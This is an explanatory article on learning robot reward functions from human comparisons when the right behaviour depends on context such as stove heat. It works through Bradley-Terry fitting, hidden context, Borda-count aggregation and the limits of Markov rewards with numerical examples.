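# Learning Rewards from Human Preferences When the Right Behaviour Depends on Context

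## What does it mean for a robot's right behaviour to depend on context?

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want it to do from their behaviour or judgements. It learns a reward function, which is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, and then tries to make that number as large as possible. Engineers use reward learning because writing such a rule by hand is harder than it looks, even for household chores.

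In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) describe a robot arm that reaches across a kitchen to the counter. While the stove is off, the arm can pass straight over it. Once the stove starts to warm, the arm should keep some distance, because rising heat could damage its end effector (the gripper or tool at its tip). When the stove is on high, the arm must stay further away. The task stays the same, and on their account so does the person's concern for safety, but distance from the stove matters more as the stove gets hotter. They call how much the distance matters its *saliency*. A reward function learned from judgements made while the stove was cold may therefore send the arm over the stove when it is hot.

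### States, features and weights

A robot's *state* is a list of numbers describing the situation at one moment. In Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' simulations, the list had 23 entries: three for the position of the arm's tip, nine for its orientation, nine for the positions of a laptop, a stove and a person, and two for changeable properties such as the heat of the stove and the fullness of a cup. A *feature* is a measured aspect of the state that the reward can depend on, such as the horizontal distance from the arm's tip to the stove or the tilt of the cup.

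The simplest reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, score a robot's whole movement in this way:

R = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The weights express a person's trade-off between broad concerns, such as safety against efficiency. That trade-off is the person's *high-level preference*.

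Suppose now that the arm has two routes to the counter, a near one that skims past the stove and a far one that goes round it. Two features describe them, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with illustrative values:

| Route | Stove distance | Efficiency | The person wants it when the stove is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.3 | 0.9 | cold |
| Far | 0.9 | 0.5 | hot |

Compared with the near route, the far route is 0.6 higher on stove distance and 0.4 lower on efficiency. If both weights are 5, the near route scores 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 and the far route scores 4.5 + 2.5 = 7, so the far route wins. Someone in more of a hurry might put a weight of 2 on stove distance and 8 on efficiency, and then the near route would win by 7.8 to 5.8. The feature values in the table are the same whether the stove is hot or cold.

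### Learning the weights from comparisons

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell started the field with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the existing practice of learning from human comparisons up to deep neural networks, for Atari games and simulated robots.

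Comparisons are practical because most people can watch two movements and say which they prefer. People cannot reliably give a robot's movement a numerical score, as Biyik and colleagues point out, and even experts struggle to demonstrate a good one on an arm with many joints.

They will not always give the same answer, though, so the usual methods treat a choice as a matter of probability. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. For the two routes it reads:

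P(person picks far over near) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(far) − R(near)))

With both weights at 5, the gap between the scores is 1, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. A gap of zero gives 0.5 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one will beat the other. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, since it depends only on the gap. If both weights double, the far route stays ahead, but the gap grows to 2 and the probability to 0.88. Larger weights in the same proportion describe a person with the same priorities who chooses more consistently.

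To learn a reward, a computer starts from the choices people made and uses this formula to look for weights under which those choices were likely. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the current weights assign to the option the person picked. With both weights at 5, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the far route and 1.31 if they chose the near route. The computer adjusts the weights until the total penalty is as small as possible.

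If a person picked the far route in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap would be about 1. Different weights can produce that gap. Weights of 3 on stove distance and 2 on efficiency do (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1), and so do weights of 5 and 5, so telling them apart takes comparisons between other routes. Much of the work by Biyik and colleagues is about choosing pairs to compare so that a small number of questions is enough.

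When nobody can list the right features in advance, a neural network can replace the weighted sum. A reward learned this way is usually called a *reward model*. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and fitted the network to their answers while the simulated robot was still practising, so its new behaviour provided new clips to compare. The experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Under the original formula, a person almost never picks the worse option once the gap is large enough. Real people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, so Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to assume a 10% chance of a random answer.

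The model is still in everyday use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents it as the basis of the standard method for training language models on human feedback. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies it to a simulated robot arm and tests it alongside a related model that handles ranked lists. The judgements come from a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text.

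Whatever form the reward R takes, the calculation represents each comparison as two options and a choice. The heat of the stove at that moment affects the calculation only if it is an input to R.

### What makes a circumstance a context

In the survey's version of the formula, "context" means everything that a language model receives before it answers. A narrower sense, from 1990s research on classification (sorting examples into classes), fits the stove example better.

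In *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, Peter Turney distinguishes primary, contextual and irrelevant features. A *primary* feature helps to predict the class on its own, because learning its value changes the probability of at least one class. A *contextual* feature changes no probability on its own but helps when combined with other features. An *irrelevant* feature never helps. For a program that recognises spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual, and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant.

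Turney gives a numerical example in which the class and the features each take the value 0 or 1. With no information, the chance of class 1 is 0.5. Learning that the primary feature equals 1 lowers that chance to 0.44, so the best guess is class 0. Learning the contextual feature alone leaves the chance at 0.5. But when both features are known to equal 1, the chance is 0.53, so the best guess becomes class 1.

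Stove heat works like the accent. Knowing only that the stove is hot doesn't help predict whether a person will choose route A or route B, because the stove is equally hot whichever route the arm takes. If we also know that A is further from the stove, we can predict that the person will choose A. With the same routes and a cold stove, we would predict B.

Whether stove distance is a primary feature depends on how often the stove is hot. If it is hot in 70% of the comparisons, someone who knows only that A is further away can predict that A is preferred and be right 70% of the time, so distance is primary. If it is hot in exactly half of them, knowing the distance alone doesn't help, and by Turney's definitions distance and heat are both contextual. Turney offers a symmetric definition of context-sensitivity, which holds in both cases, and a stricter one, which requires one of the features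 to be primary and so holds only in the 70% case. Whether a feature is primary or contextual therefore depends on the data, and two engineers who question the same person in different mixes of conditions could classify the same feature differently.

*Robust Classification with Context-Sensitive Features* gave an earlier version of Turney's definitions, which required a contextual feature to add information even when the values of all the other features were known. If the stove has two identical thermometers, neither adds information once the other's reading is known, so the earlier definition would count both as irrelevant. Turney's later definition corrects this by requiring only that a feature add information to some set of the other features. The correction matters for robots because their sensors often provide overlapping information.

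The earlier paper also describes an experiment structured much like the stove problem. Turney wanted to diagnose faults deliberately implanted in an aircraft engine, training on data from cold weather and testing on data from warm weather, and then the reverse. Thrust is a primary feature here, and outside air temperature is a contextual one. A classifier that matched each new observation to its nearest stored example averaged 42% correct. When Turney first rescaled every reading by what a healthy engine would produce in the same weather, the average rose to 55%. Both accuracies are low, and diagnosing a fault is different from predicting a preference, but the gain came from interpreting the same engine measurements in light of the weather. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues propose calibrated features, which apply a similar idea to rewards by reshaping a feature's value to suit the context.

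For a reward function, then, context means the circumstances that change how much a feature matters.

### Recorded context, hidden context and changed preferences

A person may want the near route on one occasion and the far route on another for different reasons, and these reasons require different remedies.

The most convenient case is when the robot's state includes the relevant circumstance. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a mobile robot that collects such circumstances. Its camera images go to a vision-language model, which lists the objects in view and their rough distances, notes whether people are present, and classifies the lighting and the type of room. The robot can then tell when a request such as moving more slowly in dim light applies. The record can be wrong, however. Sethuraman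 and colleagues warn that models of this type sometimes produce plausible but false output, and recording a hot stove as cold is arguably worse than not recording it at all.

Even when the state includes the circumstance, the learner must still be told, or work out, that it matters. The state in the simulated kitchen has 23 numbers, including stove heat. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues do not tell their learner which of these count as context, so it has to infer that from people's answers.

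The problem is worse when a circumstance influenced the human but the learner has no record of it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*, a broad term that also covers things like which person gave the answer. In one of their examples, a group of judges' preferences vary with the day of the week, but the learned reward does not depend on the day. In the kitchen, the person giving feedback might see a glowing ring on the stove while the robot stores only positions. Its data would then contain two identical pairs of routes with opposite answers, and nothing to explain the difference.

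A person's preferences can also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Similarly, the owner of a kitchen robot might once have insisted that it keep well away from a hot stove, but now prefer to have dinner sooner, even though the stove is just as hot.

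Carroll and colleagues consider and reject one solution, which is to treat the person's state of mind as recorded context by adding it to the robot's state. The robot could then represent that the earlier Alice and the later Alice judge the same meal differently, but this would not settle whose judgement it should follow.

No such dispute arises over the stove, because the person has held one conditional wish all along. Whether asked on a day when the stove is cold or on a day when it is hot, they would say that the arm should take the far route when the stove is hot. Alice's earlier and later wishes, by contrast, conflict even when every outward circumstance is the same.

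A log of choices alone will often fail to show which of these has happened. Suppose the owner chose the near route throughout March and the far route throughout April. The stove may have been on in April, or the owner may have grown more cautious. A temperature reading stored with each choice could help to distinguish these explanations, provided the engineers were already recording it in March.

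## When does one learned reward fail across contexts, and when is it enough?

A single reward function can work for both hot and cold stoves, because stove heat is one of the 23 numbers in the simulated kitchen's state. A function of the whole state can score the far route higher when the stove is hot and the near route higher when it is cold. Engineers could learn this function once and never change it, and the robot would still behave differently around hot and cold stoves.

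This objection is correct. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues write that traditional methods treat each new context as a separate task, so a robot must learn a new reward from scratch once the stove becomes too hot to be near. The mathematics does not require this, and the reward they propose is itself one fixed function of the features and the full state. A static reward can fail because its formula cannot express the effect of heat, because the training comparisons do not reveal that effect, or because the state leaves out something that matters.

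### Why adding heat to the sum does not help

If w_d is the weight on stove distance and w_e the weight on efficiency, the gap between the two routes' scores is:

R(far) − R(near) = 0.6 w_d − 0.4 w_e

The person wants the near route when the stove is cold, so 0.4 w_e must be larger than 0.6 w_d. They want the far route when the stove is hot, so 0.6 w_d must be larger than 0.4 w_e. No pair of weights satisfies both conditions.

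Collecting more answers doesn't change this. Suppose the stove is hot in 70% of the comparisons, and the person always chooses the far route when it is hot and the near route otherwise. The total penalty is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing the far route is 0.7, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85. A robot with this reward takes the far route every time, including the 30% of the time when the person wants the near one.

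The obvious repair is to add heat as a third feature. Let h be the heat, from 0 (cold) to 1 (hot), with its own weight w_h. The stove is equally hot whichever route the arm takes, so the gap becomes:

R(far) − R(near) = 0.6 w_d − 0.4 w_e + w_h h − w_h h

The last two terms cancel, so w_h has no effect on the choice of route. It would matter only if the robot could make the stove hotter or cooler, for instance by turning a knob.

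What does work is to multiply heat by distance and give the product a weight, w_x:

R = w_d × distance + w_e × efficiency + w_x × (distance × heat)

The gap is now 0.6 (w_d + w_x h) − 0.4 w_e, so the effective weight on distance grows with the heat. Setting w_d to 0 and the other two weights to 5 gives:

| Stove | Near route scores | Far route scores | Chance that the person picks far |
|---|---|---|---|
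| Cold (h = 0) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| Hot (h = 1) | 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 | 4.5 + 2.5 = 7 | 0.73 |

The robot switches routes when h passes two-thirds. The reward is still static, because its three weights never change, and it leads to the right route for both stoves.

Choosing a better feature would have the same effect. Suppose the engineers replace distance with the gripper's heat exposure, defined as heat × (1 − distance). When the stove is hot, exposure is 0.7 on the near route and 0.1 on the far route. When it is cold, exposure is 0 on both. With a weight of −5 on exposure and 5 on efficiency, the far route wins by 1 when the stove is hot and the near route wins by 2 when it is cold, as in the table. Whether a weighted sum fails across contexts therefore depends on which features it includes.

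However, someone has to think of the right product or feature. Three features and 23 state numbers can form 69 products, most of them useless. A product also assumes that the importance of distance grows linearly with heat, whereas a person may ignore distance below some temperature and care a great deal about it above that. A neural network can learn this kind of curve without anyone specifying it in advance, but only if the comparisons contain evidence of it.

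### What the comparisons have to contain

Suppose the engineers choose the product formula and record the heat correctly, but collect every comparison while the stove is cold. The product is then zero for both routes in every comparison, so w_x has no effect on the penalty, and values of 5 and −5 fit the answers equally well. With 5, the robot avoids a hot stove. With −5, it prefers the near route even more strongly when the stove is hot than when it is cold. A neural network trained on these comparisons would have no more information about hot stoves, and the problem would be harder to spot because no single weight represents the effect of heat.

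Covering every context soon requires a lot of data. If k circumstances each have two possible states (the stove is hot or cold, the cup is full or empty, a person is nearby or not), there are 2^k contexts. Four circumstances give 16 contexts, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. If each context needed its own reward, learned from 20 comparisons, ten circumstances would require 20,480 comparisons.

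The alternative is to learn how each feature depends on the circumstances once, then reuse it. Suppose each of three features depends on only two of the ten circumstances. Each feature then has four combinations to learn, for a total of 12 instead of 1,024. A single set of weights represents the person's high-level preferences over these features. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use this approach, and in their simulations they used 100 comparisons for each context-dependent feature.

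The saving comes from assuming that each feature depends on few circumstances. If all three features could depend on all ten circumstances in any combination, there would be 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 values to learn, which is worse than learning separate rewards. The training data can also leave gaps in coverage for a single feature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that some of their learned features still varied with distance when the stove was off, which they attribute to random sampling that missed important regions of the state space.

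Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) study the same trade-off in a more general setting in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. A *Markov decision process* is the standard way to describe a decision problem, using states, actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and rewards. They consider a family of these processes, one for each context, and note that when the K contexts are observable and nothing more is assumed, one can simply learn K different models.

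They also give a reason to be wary of putting context into the state. If a circumstance stays fixed throughout a task, the enlarged set of states splits into unconnected parts. An arm that starts beside a hot stove never enters a cold-stove state during that movement, so experience in one part doesn't automatically carry over to the other. This is a serious problem for a method that stores a separate entry for every state. The product formula avoids it because the same three weights apply in both parts.

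In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017) studied contexts that vary continuously, where the learner may assume only that similar contexts pose similar problems. They proved that the number of attempts on which the learner does badly can grow exponentially with the number of measurements describing the context. Roughly, if the learner must know each measurement to the nearest tenth, two measurements create 100 cases and six create a million. Learning becomes tractable when every context is a known mixture of a few underlying problems, because each attempt then provides information about all of them. The proof concerns learning by trial and error, and its hard cases differ in where actions lead rather than in the reward, so it supports the counting argument for human comparisons only by analogy.

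A large number of contexts is not always an obstacle, however. *Learning Efficiently Function Approximation for Contextual MDP* (2022) derives limits on the data required that depend on the complexity of the set of functions the learner chooses from, not on the number of contexts. The stove example shows why, since a single weight on distance × heat covers every possible temperature.

### Features that matter only sometimes

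Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, gave an early account of this problem for neural networks, though they studied predicting labels and copying an expert's actions, not learning rewards. Earlier research on robustness had mostly divided features into reliable ones, which a model should use, and spurious ones, which it should ignore. Ghosal and colleagues pointed out that many features are reliable only in some contexts. A self-driving car should usually ignore the speed of the car in the next lane, because that car may be running a red light or slowing to turn. At a pedestrian crossing, though, that car's braking may be the only sign of a pedestrian hidden from view.

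In their theory, a program sorts examples into two classes by a weighted sum of features. One feature is equally informative in two contexts, one common and one rare. Another predicts the class very well in the common context but indicates the wrong class in the rare one. The program also has inputs that reveal the context, but adding them to the sum cannot reverse the direction in which another feature counts, just as adding heat could not change the choice of route.

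For example, suppose that the steady feature alone gives 92% accuracy, and that the changeable feature has a tenth of the steady feature's variance in the common context and ten times that variance in the rare one. By the formulas of Ghosal and colleagues, ordinary training on data almost entirely from the common context gives nearly perfect accuracy there but 34% in the rare context, which is worse than guessing. Two established methods avoid this drop. One uses only features that work the same way everywhere, and the other minimises the error in the worst context. Both rely on the steady feature alone, so their accuracy is 92% in each context, which is below what is possible in the common one.

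Training a separate model for each context solves the problem if data are unlimited. With limited data, it is wasteful because the model for the rare context learns nothing from the common context's data, even about the feature the two contexts share. The theoretical limit on that model's error is larger by a factor of roughly 1/√p, where p is the rare context's share of the data. If that share is 1%, the factor is about ten.

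Ghosal and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a neural network flexible enough to give the right answer in both contexts. The standard methods still did poorly on limited data. The researchers' explanation is that the network must distinguish the contexts to learn which features to use, but the only evidence that there are different contexts is that different features work in them.

One proposed solution is to ask people which features matter. Annotators mark the relevant features in 10% or 20% of the examples, and a small model learns to predict the marks for the rest. The main model then trains on copies of the data with the irrelevant features scrambled or removed, so that it cannot rely on them.

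In one experiment, a simulated car had to climb a hill, and its speed reading was unreliable in some places. The car's previous action was useful in those places but misleading elsewhere. The proposed method scored −139.5 and the best alternative scored −170.4, where higher is better.

The driving experiment used recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which human annotators had marked the road users that mattered to a vehicle's path. After training on a fifth of the annotated examples, the small model predicted these marks with 84.9% accuracy. Ghosal and colleagues then tested path prediction on scenes from which they had deleted every road user that people considered irrelevant. The error was 0.817 with standard training and 0.774 with their method, an improvement of about 5%. Their method also deletes road users during training. Deleting them at random instead gave an error of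 0.815, almost the same as standard training, so the improvement depended on which road users were deleted and not just on practice with incomplete scenes.

Later work has changed both parts of the remedy. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues describe it as a switch that turns features on or off, and replace the switch with a gradual effect. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human annotators with a large language model. Given a demonstration and an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the language model marks which of 19 numbers describing the state are relevant. Training adds random noise to the other numbers and penalises the reward model if its score changes.

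Hwang and colleagues use a penalty instead of deleting the unmarked numbers, because deletion would make any mistake by the language model harmful. Their simulated people could want the robot to approach, avoid or ignore each of five things, which makes 242 preferences, and one reward model that takes the instruction as an input covers them all. It performed up to 15% better than earlier methods of this kind while using up to 4.7 times less data. However, each mark is either on or off for a whole demonstration, so the marks alone cannot express the gradual effect of a warming stove.

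### When one reward is enough

A robot may need to behave differently in two places even though the same things matter in both. On a slippery floor, it should slow down because it is more likely to hit something, even if a collision would be no worse than on a dry floor. Similarly, a table blocking the usual path changes the best route without necessarily changing the reward.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used this idea to help engineers who write rewards by hand. An engineer usually adjusts the weights until the robot behaves well in one test environment, then finds that it misbehaves in another. Ratner and colleagues instead let the engineer choose a separate reward for each environment, and they assumed that all of these rewards stem from one true reward. A candidate for the true reward becomes more probable if it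 gives high scores to the behaviour that each separate reward produced in its own environment. The program combines this evidence across environments, and the robot plans with the average of the resulting probability distribution.

Thirty people tested the method on a grid navigation task, and 60 tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. On average, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than designing one reward for all of them together. It also reduced regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible behaviour, by 69.8% in new environments. In further tests on the grid task, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, the two approaches performed about equally well.

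A common reward existed in these experiments because the researchers chose one in advance. They showed participants the movement it produced, and the participants tried to reproduce that movement by adjusting the weights. If designers set separate rewards for a cold kitchen and a hot one, with only distance and efficiency as features, their choices would contradict each other and the method would produce a compromise. If distance × heat were also a feature, a common reward would exist and the method could look for it.

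Two recent papers examine how many environments are needed to find a common reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If a kitchen contains no vase, comparing routes through it can't reveal how much the person cares about vases. More generally, feedback can only reveal how the person weighs differences that occur among the available routes.

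They propose choosing environments that each display differences the others don't, then choosing informative questions within each environment. They tested this on two sets of 50 small grid worlds, holding out ten from each set. Rewards taught this way had zero regret on the held-out worlds in one set and close to zero in the other, using between four and twelve environments on average. Spreading the same number of questions at random left substantially more regret. The teacher in these simulations knew the true reward and used it to select the questions, which a person with only an intuitive sense of what they want could not do.

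Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study changes in *dynamics*, meaning where actions lead. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity in a reward. Villin and colleagues ask which dynamics a learner should request, for example by changing the friction or mass of objects a robot handles. Their method first tries each option in turn, then requests demonstrations under the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

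Villin et al. and Larian et al. both assume that one weighted sum of known features is correct everywhere. If so, varied training environments help to identify the reward. But if a feature's importance depends on the circumstances and the formula can't represent this, adding environments only adds contradictory evidence.

### When the current state leaves something out

Suppose a robot records whether a burner is on but not how hot it is. For ten minutes after someone switches the burner off, the robot's arm should still keep away. But the recorded state is the same as if the stove had been off all day, so a reward that depends only on that state must give both situations the same score.

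A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks such rewards can express. One way to define a task is to list the acceptable *policies*, or complete rules for choosing an action in each state. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same total and every other policy earns less. Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks no Markov reward does this.

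Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Its position does not show which way it has been going. Another example has two states and two actions, A and B, and the robot must choose A in exactly one of the states. No reward for each action in each state can make only the acceptable policies optimal, which is easiest to see if the robot visits each state once, whatever it does. The acceptable policies are then "A then B" and "B then A", and both must earn the highest total, say 10. Between them they collect the rewards for both actions in both states, which add up to 20. The unacceptable policies "A then A" and "B then B" collect the same four rewards between them, so their totals also add up to 20. Neither can earn more than 10, so both earn exactly 10, as much as the acceptable policies.

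The definition is stricter than many practical purposes require. An engineer who wants a robot to keep moving in any one direction could reward it for moving east. That reward produces acceptable behaviour, although it doesn't treat north, south and west as equally good. Abel and colleagues also tested a looser definition, under which acceptable policies may earn different totals as long as each beats every unacceptable one. More tasks were expressible under this definition, but not all. In nearly every condition they tried, some tasks drawn at random in small environments were inexpressible, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

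Abel and colleagues proved that a task can be expressible with a reward in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Ratner and colleagues' assumption that a common reward exists can therefore be false even when every separate reward works perfectly. For a finite set of environments that share the same states and actions, an efficient algorithm finds a single reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. To use it, the engineer must be able to state the task exactly and describe each environment fully, which is rarely possible for a household robot.

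*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which revisits these counterexamples, specifies that the restrictions apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space as the environment. Adding information to the state can therefore remove some of the restrictions. A thermometer on the burner, or a timer that starts when someone switches the burner off, would let a fixed reward distinguish a cooling stove from a cold one. For the robot on the grid, the state would only need to include the direction of its first move.

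Storing the entire history instead would bring back the counting problem. Ten on/off circumstances have 1,024 possible combinations at one moment, but about a thousand trillion possible histories over five moments. Abel and colleagues cite this kind of growth as one reason for focusing on Markov rewards.

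## What does a reward model learn when the context was not recorded?

If the kitchen robot has no thermometer, the stove's heat is hidden context, because it affects the person's choices but is not part of the reward model's input.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe several other ways this happens. A company may pool judgements from people who were given different instructions, some asked which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without including the instructions in the reward model's input. It may also pool judgements from people who disagree with each other. Ordinary mistakes fit the definition too, if we treat them as random changes in how good each option seems at that moment. In all these cases the reward model has to give each option a single score, even when the judgements conflict.

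### A stove that is hot one time in five

Say the stove is hot in 20% of the comparisons. The near route is worth 1 to the person when the stove is cold, because it saves time, and −10 when it is hot, because the heat may ruin the gripper. The far route is worth 0 either way. The person always picks the better route for the conditions, so the near route wins 80% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win probability of 0.8 means that the near route's score is higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

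But the near route is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 on average. A robot that maximises the learned reward will take the near route on every trip, even though the far route is better on average.

Now suppose a hot stove would destroy the whole arm, so the near route is worth −1,000 when the stove is hot. The person's answers would be the same, and so would the gap of 1.39, because a comparison records only which option is better, not by how much. The learned reward therefore reflects how often a rare condition occurs, but not how high its stakes are.

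Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with people instead of stoves. A chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, while a minority lose information they need to afford college.

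### Why the scores follow the Borda count

With two options, the learned reward is higher for the one the majority prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with more than two, standard preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is an option's average chance of beating the alternatives. The term comes from a voting rule.

To see why, take one option and imagine raising its score a little. The total penalty falls if the option wins more often than the current scores predict, and rises if it wins less often. When the penalty is as small as possible, no adjustment helps, so the two rates must match:

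average predicted chance that A beats the others = average observed rate at which A beats the others

The right-hand side is A's Borda count. On the left, a higher score means a better predicted chance against each opponent, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

An example from their proofs shows how this can go wrong. The worth of options A and B depends on a hidden circumstance, while C is always worth 2. The last column gives the scores that best fit the comparisons, with C's score set to 0.

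| Option | Worth | Average worth | Win rates against the other two | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 60% of cases, otherwise 0 | 6 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 1.03 |
| B | 3 in 90% of cases, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 1.17 |
| C | always 2 | 2 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 0 |

B's average win rate is 65% and A's is 60%, so B gets the highest score. Yet A is worth more than twice as much on average and beats each of the others in most comparisons. The fitted scores imply that A beats B 46% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. One score per option can't reproduce all three pairwise win rates, so the fit matches only the averages.

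The ranking also depends on which options the engineers chose to compare. Without C, A would come first, because it beats B 60% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses the related problem that adding near-copies of an option can change the scores. A route planner that proposes thirty slight variations on one path could cause this by accident. One remedy the paper describes gives less weight to options that closely resemble many others, though someone then has to define how similar two options are.

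The matching of averages is an old result, which Halpern and colleagues trace back through Bradley and Terry to Zermelo. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward that can give every option its own score. A weighted sum of features cannot set each score separately, because changing one weight changes many scores. For such rewards, Halpern and colleagues report a proof that the fitted reward can rank one option above another even when everyone asked prefers the second. The Borda result is therefore an idealisation, and a robot whose reward has only a few weights can do worse than that result suggests.

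### Would counting majorities fix it?

In the table, A is what voting theorists call a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists not choosing a Condorcet winner as one of the known failures that reward learning inherits from Borda count.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this failure is less common in practice than the theorem suggests. Companies usually pay for only one label per pair, and they proved that reward learning ranks a Condorcet winner first when every pair has exactly one label. If there are several labels per pair, engineers can get the same guarantee by replacing them with the majority label. The learned reward then ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win, which is known as the Copeland rule.

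Majority labels would put A first in the table, but they would make the stove case worse. They would record the near route as the winner every time, erasing the 20% of answers that pointed to a danger, and the fitted gap would grow without limit instead of stopping at 1.39. Collecting a single label per pair doesn't help either, because that label is then the whole majority. If the person gave it on a cold afternoon, the model would learn the same preference for hot afternoons.

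*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example where both rules fail. It has three strategies and three queries, which serve as the contexts. One strategy is best on two queries and worst on the third. Another is second on all three and has the highest total worth. Borda count picks the first strategy by 4 points to 3. The Copeland rule would also pick the first strategy, because it beats each rival on two of the three queries. A moderately cautious route that is never ideal and never disastrous could lose in the same way.

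### When the learned ranking is right anyway

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average worth if the hidden context shifts each option's worth independently, by amounts drawn from the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Everyday lapses of attention might come close to this. Stove heat doesn't, because it changes the near route's worth from 1 to −10 and leaves the far route's worth unchanged.

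Outside such cases, no algorithm can recover the average from the choices alone. Suppose option B is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half, and the alternative is always worth 0. B's average worth is 1. If B were instead worth 1 half the time and −3 the other half, its average would be −1. B wins half the comparisons in both cases, so any method that uses only the choices must produce the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong in at least one of them.

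Numerical ratings would avoid the problem, since fitting a reward to them by least squares recovers the average worth, but people find it hard to rate a robot's movements reliably. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that when the hidden context is who is answering, aiming for average worth could give control to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

Comparisons contain some information about stakes when people make mistakes. Someone who chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula errs more often when the options are close in value, so the error rate depends on the size of the difference. If the values in the stove example were ten times smaller, at 0.1 when the stove is cold and −1 when it is hot, the person would pick the near route 52% of the time when it is cold and 27% when it is hot. The overall rate would be 47%, and the learned reward would correctly rank the far route higher.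 At the original scale the person makes fewer mistakes, but the learned reward wrongly ranks the near route higher, because the person picks it 73% of the time when the stove is cold and almost never when it is hot, or 58% overall.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss as the best achievable average worth divided by the average worth that training delivers. Halpern and colleagues report that, in the worst case for standard reward learning, this ratio grows at least in proportion to how decisively people choose, and that no rule using one comparison per person can stop it from growing.

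### Dangers that everyone sees, and dangers that come and go

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, offer an explanation of how reward learning can produce safe behaviour even if rare hazards disappear into the majority. They suppose that people have different goals but all attach the same large penalty to unsafe actions. If the penalty outweighs any difference that personal goals could make, everybody ranks every safe movement above every unsafe one, and so does the learned reward, whatever the mix of people.

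Their second theorem covers the matters on which contexts disagree. If one context supplies a large enough share of the data, the learned ranking is identical to that context's ranking. With two options the threshold is one half, so if a stove is cold 80% of the time, the learned ranking is the one that suits a cold stove. With ten options the threshold can be as high as 90%.

Lin and Brown checked both results in simulation, with one group of users supplying ten times as much data as the others. In one environment, that group wanted a target speed of 0, while others wanted 5. The learned reward still scored safe movements above unsafe ones, but it overrated the behaviour that group wanted. They then used such rewards as a safety term on new tasks. Averaged over the weights they tried for that term, performance fell by at least 0.1 when the data were unbalanced, on a scale where 1 is the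 performance of an agent that knew the true safety penalty. An alternative that built new behaviour from skills learned from the crowd lost less than 0.02.

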